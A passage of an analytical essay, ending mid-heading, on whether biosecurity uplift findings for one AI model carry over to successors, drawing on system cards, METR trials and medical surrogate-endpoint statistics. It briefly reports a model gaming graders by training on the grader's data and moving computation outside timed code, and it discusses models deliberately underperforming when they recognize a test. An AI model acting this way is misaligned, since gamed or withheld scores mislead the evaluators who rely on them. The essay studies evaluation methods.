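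Mythos 5 is ahead of Sonnet 5 on every row, mostly by a wide margin, so it works as an upper bound. Opus 4.7 would not have worked, because Sonnet 5 beat it at writing a compiler.

Anthropic's argument was looser for its CB-2 threshold, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The company found Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion it had reached about Opus 4.8, that the model gives limited uplift to people who lack the ability to develop such weapons. But a claim that two models are comparable needs a limit on how much they can differ, and Anthropic didn't set one. Sonnet 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 on a test of virology questions with images (0.45 against 0.47) but mostly above both Opus models at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

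Mythos 5 would have given an upper bound for Sonnet 5 on these tests, since Anthropic found Sonnet 5 weaker. However, Anthropic had described its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as much less clear than its verdicts on earlier models, which would have made the bound less reassuring.

This kind of argument relies on low scores, so anything that lowers them artificially weakens it. Anthropic partly addressed this by testing several snapshots of Sonnet 5 from different stages of training, along with a helpful-only version, and reporting the highest score on each test. It also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The effects on behavior have been modest so far, but a model that recognized a test and held back would seem to be within safe capability limits when it wasn't.

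The assumption that uplift never falls as ability rises may also be wrong, because a user needs to understand and trust the answers. A slightly weaker model that explains each step could help a novice more than a stronger one whose answers are written for experts. Sonnet 5 scored lower on the long virology task partly because its answers left out steps, so tests can detect differences in explanation as well as in knowledge. It is unknown whether a beginner in a laboratory would be affected in the same way.

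Three weeks after releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, its next top model, Anthropic could no longer use it as an upper bound on a newer model's capabilities in every area. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, together with Fable 5.1, which is the same model with extra safeguards for general use, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model is "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 in AI research and matches or exceeds it on every cyber test in the report.

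Anthropic therefore needed evidence about Opus 5.5 itself. It reported that the model remains far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures still show no sustained doubling in pace. It also brought in outside testers from METR (2026), who had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify whether the model stayed below a particular threshold in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic considered the external findings consistent with its own conclusion.

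For novel weapons, Anthropic made a narrower comparison. It had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 because of particular weaknesses, and Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several" of them. This is a better argument than general similarity, because if one missing skill blocks the whole task, gains elsewhere matter less and the evaluator can concentrate on that skill. But "several" leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses. If it did, the verdict depends on whether the unimproved ones alone are enough to stop a weapons program.

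Overall rankings can't settle whether an old result applies to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the model as not more capable "overall" than Fable 5, but a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at the one thing a novice was missing. A bound therefore has to hold for each relevant ability separately.

### Working out a margin

Most successors are more capable than the reference model, and then the question becomes how much more is tolerable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this. Researchers would use past human studies to fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

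$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Each $BM$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the change in uplift associated with a change in that score. Researchers could then forecast uplift for a minor new version from its benchmark scores alone. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for forecasts above a threshold chosen in advance.

The same idea, turned around, gives a margin. The following example is invented and uses a single proxy test scored from 0 to 1. The original study found an uplift ratio of 1.8, and the level of concern is 2.5. Past studies suggest that each rise of 0.05 in the proxy score adds 0.10 to the natural logarithm of the uplift ratio, so the slope $\beta$ is 0.10/0.05 = 2.0. Working with logarithms means that equal gains in score multiply the uplift by equal factors. If the successor scores $\Delta$ higher than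 the reference model, its predicted uplift $U_1$ is

$$\ln U_1=\ln 1.8+2.0\,\Delta$$

Setting $U_1$ to 2.5 gives the largest tolerable rise:

$$\Delta_{\max}=\frac{\ln(2.5/1.8)}{2.0}=\frac{0.3285}{2.0}=0.164$$

If the reference model scored 0.60, a successor could score up to 0.764 before the predicted uplift reached the level of concern.

That treats both the slope and the original result as exact, which they never are. Suppose that the slope has a standard error of 0.6. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.6 = 2.99, and dividing 0.3285 by this steeper slope reduces the margin to about 0.11. A third of the room has gone because nobody knows exactly how strongly the proxy score predicts uplift. (Whether anyone can estimate such a slope at all is a harder problem.)

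The original study's result is itself uncertain. If the logarithm of its ratio has a standard error of 0.10, the upper limit for the reference model's uplift is 2.12 instead of 1.8. This halves the room left for the successor's gains, from 0.3285 to 0.164 on the log scale.

| Uncertainty that the calculation includes | Largest tolerable rise in proxy score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.164 |
| The slope | 0.110 |
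| The original result (standard error 0.10) | 0.082 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.074 |
| An original study whose interval includes 2.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the original study hasn't ruled out that the reference model itself is at the level of concern, so it provides no reassuring result to apply to another model, even an identical one.

This condition is hard to meet. For a ratio of 1.8 to have an upper limit below 2.5, the standard error on the log scale must be under 0.20. Active Site's ratio for virus production was 1.54, but its interval reached 3.29, which is above the 2.5 limit. Zhang and colleagues' study was more precise, with a standard error of roughly 0.245, judging by the width of its interval. But a ratio of 1.8 with that precision would have an upper limit of about 2.7, which is also above 2.5.

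The successor's score is uncertain too, so the successor passes only if the upper confidence limit of the rise in score is below the margin. If it scores 0.06 higher than the reference model, with a standard error of 0.02 for the difference, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.06 + 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.093. The successor then passes if the margin is 0.11 but fails if it is 0.074, although the measured rise is below both. This is the upper of the two one-sided tests that drug regulators use.

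Someone has to set the level of concern by deciding how much extra help to would-be attackers is acceptable, which this arithmetic can't determine. That decision depends on how many people might try, how much harm each could do and how often they would succeed unaided. The people responsible should set the level before they see the successor's score, because a company with a finished model to sell will be tempted to raise it slightly.

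### Drift along a chain of releases

A series of releases can drift just as a series of manufacturing changes can, if the developer compares each one only with the release before it. In the invented example, a developer might adopt a cautious-looking rule that no release may score more than 0.05 above its predecessor. That is less than a third of the original margin of 0.164. If every release uses the full allowance, the predicted uplift rises like this:

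| Model | Rise since previous release | Rise since reference model | Predicted uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 1.80 |
| First release | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| Second release | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Third release | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.43 |
| Fourth release | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.69 |

The fourth release is above the level of concern, although it passed the same test as the others. With the steeper slope of 2.99, the third release is already above that level. Comparing with the reference model reveals the problem, because the total rise of 0.20 exceeds 0.164.

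Drug researchers call this "biocreep". When an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a company tests its new drug against the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. The trial has to show that the new drug is worse by no more than a set margin. Suppose 80% of patients recover from an infection with the original drug and 50% with a placebo, and the margin is 10 percentage points. A second drug might have a recovery rate of 70%, a third 60%, and a fourth 50%, which is no better than a placebo. Each is right at the margin when compared with the drug before it, and in large enough trials such drugs would sometimes pass. The usual protection is to compare each new drug with the one that beat a placebo in a trial.

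Drug researchers also set the margin cautiously. They commonly start from the low end of the interval for the original drug's benefit over placebo, so if that benefit was measured imprecisely, the new drug can be only slightly worse. The AI example uses the high end of the interval for uplift, also out of caution.

Biocreep in medicine requires some bad luck, because a new drug may well be better than the old one, whereas AI models normally become more capable with each release. The specific abilities that matter for weapons may not improve every time, but a rule that allows a small gain per release will eventually allow a large cumulative gain.

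Anthropic's reuse of its weapons verdict for Sonnet 5 slightly resembles such a chain. The verdict came from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded overall that this model, too, didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two links are not a serious drift, and Sonnet 5 was compared with a stronger model, which is safer than a comparison with a weaker one. But anyone who wants to reuse the Sonnet 5 verdict for a later Sonnet should go back to the model on which people gathered the most direct evidence.

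### Results that expire while the model stays the same

Non-inferiority trials also assume that the original drug still works as well as it did in its own placebo trial, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. This can stop being true even if the drug doesn't change, for instance when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Uplift results have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree.

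Users get better with practice, and they pass on what works. The tools around the model improve too, so that it can search, run programs or work for longer without help. One of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 illustrates how much the setting matters. Models had to predict how well certain RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. In the normal version, they had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a second version, they had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on earlier attempts by a stronger model. Sonnet 5 had been behind Opus 4.8 at prediction in the normal version, but in the second version the same model improved on every measure and performed about as well overall as Opus 4.8. People who share successful conversations online give one another similar help.

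A ratio can hide this growth if the comparison group also improves. Suppose 18% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, and two years later the rates are 36% and 20%. The ratio is 1.8 both times, but twice as many people can do the dangerous task. A level of concern expressed as a ratio therefore needs either a fixed comparison group, such as people using the search tools of a stated year, or a second limit on the success rate itself.

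*When benchmark inferences do not compose* treats a new version number as the most visible reason to re-examine a conclusion, but not the only one. It also counts any change in the tested system's prompts, its searchable documents, its users' requests or the failures that people observe as enough reason.

### METR's developer trials

The best-documented case of a result from human testing going out of date comes from software development, where METR ran two trials less than a year apart. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code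 editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Many people cited the result as evidence that AI slows down experienced programmers.

The second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its report on the results, METR (2026) gave separate estimates for the two groups. The last column below converts them into a ratio of speed with AI to speed without it, so that a number above 1 means that AI helped:

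| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Second trial, returning | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Second trial, new | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |

Neither of the later results is significantly different from no effect, but checking whether the old result still holds means comparing the trials with each other. For the returning developers, the effect of AI on working time improved by about 31%, with a rough range of 5% to 50% if the trials are treated as independent and their intervals as 95% intervals. The first trial's finding had probably stopped being true for these developers, even though the second trial alone couldn't show that AI helped them.

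METR thinks the real speedup was larger, because AI had changed who would take part. More developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI made the most difference. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their reported hours hard to interpret.

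METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change and described its method as "now unreliable" in a progress report (METR, 2026). It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and random assignment of developers instead of individual tasks. Assigning developers would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but would make it even harder to find volunteers for the group without AI.

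METR also surveyed people in May (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The trend agrees with the trials, but the numbers are somewhat doubtful because the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

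Between the two trials, the models improved, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became common, and developers learned to use both, so the change in results is larger than users' growing skill alone would have produced. These effects can't be separated by comparing the two trials. The change was also measured in programming, where people practice with AI every day, and novices in a virus laboratory may learn more slowly.

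Still, the size of the change gives some idea of how quickly a margin can disappear. Return to the invented example, and suppose that better users and tools add an amount $g$ to the log of uplift each year. After $t$ years, the largest tolerable rise in the proxy score is

$$\Delta_{\max}(t)=\frac{\ln(2.5/1.8)-g\,t}{2.0}$$

If $g$ is 0.15, the margin falls from 0.164 to 0.089 after one year and to zero after about two years and two months, when the old result no longer clears even the reference model. Adding the original study's standard error of 0.10 shortens this to about 13 months. For METR's returning developers, the log of the speed ratio rose by about 0.37 between the trials, more than the 0.33 rise that would reduce the example's margin to zero.

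## Can automated tests stand in for a new human study?

The margin in the invented example depended on a slope, which is how much uplift rises for each point gained on a proxy test. Without a trustworthy slope, nobody can say how much better a successor may score before a new human study is needed. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure something quick, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting years to count strokes. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint, and some surrogates have turned out to be badly wrong.

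### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose extra beats largely disappeared, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate measure in everyone who entered the comparison. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%).

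The extra beats did predict death, probably because damaged heart muscle caused both. But the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms, and counting extra beats couldn't detect this.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the outcome that matters. The treatment has to change $S$, it has to change $T$, and $S$ has to predict $T$. The last condition is the hardest to meet:

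$$P(T \mid S, Z)=P(T \mid S)$$

This means that once a doctor knows a patient's value of $S$, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about $T$. The whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate. The CAST drugs violated this condition, because patients taking them were more likely to die than other patients with the same number of extra beats. A small trial can appear to meet the condition because it has too few patients to detect an effect that bypasses the surrogate.

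A surrogate can predict outcomes well from patient to patient and still be useless for comparing treatments, as extra heartbeats were. To learn whether it works for treatments, researchers compare many trials and ask whether the drugs that change the surrogate most also improve the outcome most:

$$\text{effect on } T \text{ in trial } i = a + b \times (\text{effect on } S \text{ in trial } i) + \text{error}$$

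Each trial contributes one point to this line, however many patients it had. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate partly because many trials across several drug classes have linked larger falls in pressure to fewer strokes.

AI evaluators depend even more on comparing trials. A benchmark score describes the model, not the person using it, so everyone in the model group of an uplift study has the same score. A study of one model therefore can't show how uplift changes with the score, just as a trial of a single dose can't show how a drug's effect changes with the dose. Measuring that relationship requires testing several models on people in the same way.

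### One data point per model

The regression proposed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* is a comparison of this kind, with benchmark scores as the surrogate and uplift as the outcome. The paper recommends choosing different benchmarks for different dangers. Researchers might predict biological uplift from graduate-level biology exams and a test of how reliably a model follows instructions, and hacking uplift from general coding tests and tests of writing exploits.

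The human spot checks in this proposal are essential. If researchers ran human trials only after high forecasts, they would never discover a model with high uplift but a low forecast. They would do better to choose some models for human testing at random, and each of these trials would also add a point to the regression.

Few data points are available so far. The paper lists nine public evaluations, four of which give no ratio. The other five give nine ratios in total, for tasks as different as planning an attack and writing a laboratory protocol, and only one of these five evaluations has public data. The paper identifies small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods as problems.

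Two of the nine ratios are for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same task. When Anthropic released the model in February 2025, it reported that access to a version without safeguards multiplied people's scores for planning how to acquire a bioweapon by about 2.1. Participants from a contractor scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic staff scored 27% and 57%. Three months later, in its safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic put the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53. It attributed this figure to an updated scoring rubric from Deloitte, the consulting firm that graded the plans. Apparently Deloitte rescored the earlier trial without any new participants.

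The change of rubric lowered the logarithm of the ratio by about 0.32. In the invented example, the margin between the original result and the level of concern was only 0.33, so a similar change could have used up nearly all of it. A change of rubric could also have reversed a comparison: Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 on the new rubric looks like a drop from the old-rubric figure of 2.1, but it is a rise from the new-rubric figure of 1.53.

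Anthropic's best series for a regression comes from another trial, in which people with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic published ratios for three models in its report on Claude Opus 4.5. The scores without a model in this table follow from dividing the score with the model by the ratio:

| Model | Days allowed | Score with the model | Score without | Uplift ratio |
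|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 |

Between the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials, the score of participants using the model rose by 34%, but its ratio to the control group's score rose by only 8%, because the later control group also had two extra days and scored higher. Anthropic was right to divide by each trial's own control group, but the model and the conditions still changed together between trials.

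For all three models, Anthropic also published scores on an automated test of "creative biology", questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The scores were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.524. If $x$ is the score, the best-fitting line through the three points is

$$\ln U = a + 3.2\,x$$

The line accounts for 77% of the variation in log uplift, but the 95% interval for its slope runs from −19 to +26, so the data are compatible with uplift falling steeply as the score rises. The cautious calculation requires the one-sided upper limit of 14.4, which reduces the tolerable rise in score to 0.023. Anthropic gave an uncertainty of ±0.08 for Opus 4's score alone, so the test couldn't measure a rise that small.

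More models would help quickly at first. This table assumes that further models would have the same spread of scores and the same scatter around the line, and keeps the room of 0.33 from the earlier example:

| Models tested on people | Upper limit of the slope | Tolerable rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.075 |
| Slope known exactly | 3.2 | 0.102 |

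Ten comparable trials would give a usable slope, but they would cost $19 million if each cost as much as Active Site's. Testing several models in each trial would be much cheaper. A regression on several benchmarks needs even more models. With three models and two benchmarks, the equation fits any data perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the benchmarks predict trial results.

Even a good fit might not reflect anything about biology. The models came out in February, May and November 2025, and the number of months since February accounts for 75% of the variation in log uplift, almost as much as the creative biology score. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark that rises over time will appear to predict uplift. A benchmark that only tracks the release date would fail for a point release or fine-tuned variant, which may improve at one thing and not another.

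Anthropic's tests of its two Claude 4 models give some idea of how hard it is to choose the right benchmark. Each row compares them with Sonnet 3.7, using the updated rubric for uplift:

| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio for acquisition planning | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Virology questions with images | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
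| Creative biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts (of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Only the long virology tasks rank the three models in the same order as the human trial. A test that ranked them at random would do so one time in six, so a company with a dozen tests could expect two to match by chance. The human ranking is also uncertain, since the groups had only 8 to 10 people and the difference between 1.53 and 1.70 could easily be chance. The much greater uplift from Opus 4 than from Sonnet 3.7 is less likely to be due to chance, but a company relying on the weapons questions would have seen no improvement.

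### Able models and less able users

Automated tests look most useful when the human task resembles a test. Zhang and colleagues gave novices benchmark questions and computer tasks, and found that they were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. The models scored well by themselves on these questions, and so did people with access to them. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

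But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A person could apparently lose part of the benefit by asking the wrong question or overruling a correct answer. The study also had only 57 participants. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. The ratio therefore depends on a few people answering many questions, and it isn't clear how well it would hold for others.

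The gap between how models performed alone and how people performed using them was much larger in a medical study. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Models given the same descriptions directly identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group using any sources they liked did at least as well as the people using models. Users often left out important symptoms, and sometimes didn't pick the right condition when the model mentioned it.

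The participants were ordinary members of the public using models from 2024, and a determined attacker would probably try harder. Still, anyone who used the models' own score of 94.9% to predict how people would perform with their help would have expected a large benefit, and there was none. The benchmark measured only the models' knowledge, which was one of several things people's results depended on.

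Hands-on work adds more steps between a model's test score and what a person can do with its help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to o3, but the trial found no clear benefit on its main measure. Only 4 of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, so even this small trial shows that a novice with an expert-level model does not perform like an expert.

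The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made roughly this mistake. Their predicted uplift ratio of about 2.3 may be right, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62, but they clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with models. The observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. That interval excludes both the overall median forecast of 27% and the 16% forecast by the superforecasters, the most accurate group. Parry and colleagues mention that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected. People have therefore underestimated how well models do on tests while overestimating what novices can do with them in a laboratory, so an expert panel can't safely replace a regression.

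Human uplift is only an indirect measure of the risk of real attacks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would change the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk. Using a benchmark to predict human uplift adds a second step of inference, and errors at the two steps can add up.

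For written plans, the gap between a model working alone and a person using it may be closing. In a later round of the virus protocol trial, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own. Graders counted an average of 4.0 critical failures in these and 4.3 in the protocols of the 12 people who used the model. If this holds up, a developer could estimate how well people would write such a protocol with the model's help by having the model write it alone. Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

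### How scores mislead about successors

A proxy that worked for the reference model can stop working for its successor, most often because the test has become too easy. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called its automated tests for advanced biological threats "largely saturated", meaning models score so highly that the tests can no longer rule out dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models rapidly saturated all the publicly described biorisk benchmarks it covers, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills.

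Saturation is especially dangerous in an equivalence test. Two very different models may both score about 97%, so the difference between their scores is tiny, the interval around it is narrow, and the successor passes easily. A developer could then conclude that the models are similar when both have only reached the test's ceiling.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how this happens. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

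$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Suppose the reference model has an ability of 3 and its successor an ability of 4. They would score 95.3% and 98.2% on questions of difficulty 0, and 38% and 62% on questions of difficulty 3.5. With 100 questions of each kind, the difference in scores is about as large as its standard error on the easy questions and more than three times as large on the hard ones. A test with only easy questions could therefore make the successor look equivalent, even though hard questions would show a clear difference.

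*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), a RAND report, applied this theory to biology tests. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A developer that looked only at total scores could miss these gains, because the old, easy questions would dilute them.

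Scores can also be too high if test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, because the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Anthropic found some leakage of this kind in its computational biology tasks, where the Claude 4 models could get very high scores by searching the literature or using what they already knew. An inflated score is worse for the reference model, where it hides a real improvement in the successor, than for the successor, where it only leads to a needless human study.

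Models can also exploit the scoring. In one AI research test, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting program on them. In another, it moved its calculations outside the part of the program that the grader timed. Anthropic checked the best runs by hand and excluded such results, but a company that compares dozens of releases automatically might not catch them.

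A model's score can fall even when its ability doesn't. On one long virology task, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview. As with Sonnet 5, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps. In the same report, six teams planned a defense against a crop disease. On three of them, biologists without specialist knowledge of plant disease worked with Mythos 5 and experts in using such models. Two of those three outperformed all three teams that included specialists. The sample was small, but an outside panel also judged Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview. A developer that used the virology task as its only proxy would have concluded that the successor was slightly less dangerous.

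Changes to the testing software can have similar effects. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that errors in tool use had slightly affected its earlier scores for Opus 4.8. A comparison is therefore more reliable if the developer runs both models on the same software instead of copying the reference model's score from an old report.

A model may also do worse than it can because it refuses, recognizes that it's being tested, or lacks time or tools. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they ran models alone on a long virology task, so a successor that refused more often would have seemed less capable. Using a helpful-only version usually solves this problem, but on one of its long virology tasks, Anthropic got higher scores from the finished Claude 4 models than from their helpful-only versions.

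Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for, because a model that withholds an answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know it. Human trials offer some protection, since participants' messages look more like ordinary use than exam questions do, but a model could still recognize a trial and underperform.

Lack of resources is easier to fix. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, estimates that human participants in an RNA design test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It recommends that Anthropic raise the model's computing budget or show how scores change as the budget grows. If a successor's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured score is only a lower limit, so a developer can't use it to show that the model is below a margin.

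### Better proxy tests

Developers can respond to saturation by using harder questions, and item response theory helps to choose them. A developer could keep the questions that separate the reference model from its successor and drop the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict models' performance. Such a short test would cost little to run on every release, and the developer could keep unused questions secret to limit leakage. But a question that separates two models well may be unrelated to what stops a novice, so researchers would need to check that people using the models fail on the same things.

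Scoring each step of a task can help connect automated test results to human results. In Anthropic's virus protocol trial, graders check 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the whole procedure. They apply the same rubric to people without a model, people with a model and, in the Mythos Preview round, the model alone. This puts all three results on one scale, so a developer can see where the model helps and whether users manage to use that help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* likewise asks every study to include an AI-only condition. Step scores also vary from person to person within one trial, so researchers can study whether getting a particular step right predicts success, which they can't do with a benchmark score.

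The step counts also show why a straight line may be the wrong model. Participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 18 points are equally difficult and independent of each other. The chance of a protocol with no critical failure is then

$$\left(1-\frac{6.6}{18}\right)^{18}\approx 0.03\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(1-\frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18}\approx 0.7\%$$

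At an average of 1.8 failures, it would be 15%. Some people are better than others, so real mistakes cluster and the true figures would differ. But whenever a task requires every step to go right, the success rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A slope estimated from early models would then underestimate the uplift from later ones.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for concern on this trial. Before testing Opus 4.5, it decided that an uplift ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 came close on both, with a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 failures. In the next report, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, explaining that experts thought this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. That may well be right, since even one critical failure ruins the procedure. But Mythos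 Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold. If a forecast above a threshold is supposed to trigger a new human study, a developer shouldn't be able to change the threshold between releases without showing what the result would have been under the old one.

Using several proxies protects against the failure of any one of them, as long as they fail for different reasons. Three sets of multiple-choice virology questions would probably saturate together. A better mix of proxies might include hard questions, long tasks scored step by step, and an unpublished laboratory problem. The successor would still have to stay within the margin on every test, which makes false alarms more common. If an equivalent successor has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

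Evaluators also have to decide how closely a proxy must track uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that a safe practice task can stand in for a dangerous one if uplift on the two has a correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, uplift on the practice task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one. A correlation that low might be enough to decide which models to study first, but it is far too weak to justify skipping a study.

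Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial that measures the benefit itself, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. An AI developer could likewise release a successor based on its proxy scores and start a human study at once. This would work only for models the developer can still restrict or withdraw, which excludes those whose weights people have already downloaded.

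## Can old study records or a small new trial update the result?

Active Site kept the participants' conversations with the models, web searches and laboratory notebooks from its uplift study, so researchers can see where people went wrong. If someone failed because the model gave bad advice, and a successor gives good advice on the same problem, the old result probably understates what people could do with the successor. Researchers can use the records to estimate roughly by how much, but the estimate depends on assumptions that only new evidence from people can check.

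### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, and RAND published an analysis of these records. Rodriguez and colleagues focused on molecular cloning, the one core task at which people with models had done slightly worse than people without them. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, choose a method for joining them, and then join them in the lab. The researchers studied the first two steps, which need only a computer, because later success depended on them, a model with enough information should get them right, and the notebooks showed what each person had done.

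In the trial's original coding, picking the pieces looked easy. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those had the correct pieces in their requests. Only 12 went on to make the correct products, so most failures seemed to happen at the bench. But many people had requested several pieces, of which the correct ones were only some, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore coded this step again, using the pieces that each person joined in their last attempt:

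| Stage | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| People with models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate from the last stage before the bench | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people, 31 started lab work with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Hands-on skill was still an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

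The trial paper already contained hints of this. Hong and colleagues reported that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request sooner than the internet group but reached a correct one at a similar rate. They also lost confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

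Newer models do better on the same problem. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method, but a 2026 model recommends the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse, which matters because novices write a lot of them.

Some people had taken the trial as evidence that the need for practical know-how, which nobody can learn from text, protects against misuse. Rodriguez and colleagues write that if this barrier is insurmountable, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract laboratories (quoted in Turner 2026, *November 2026 links*). The new coding makes the barrier look lower, because about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials failed because of a problem that better advice could have fixed.

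### Carrying part of a result over

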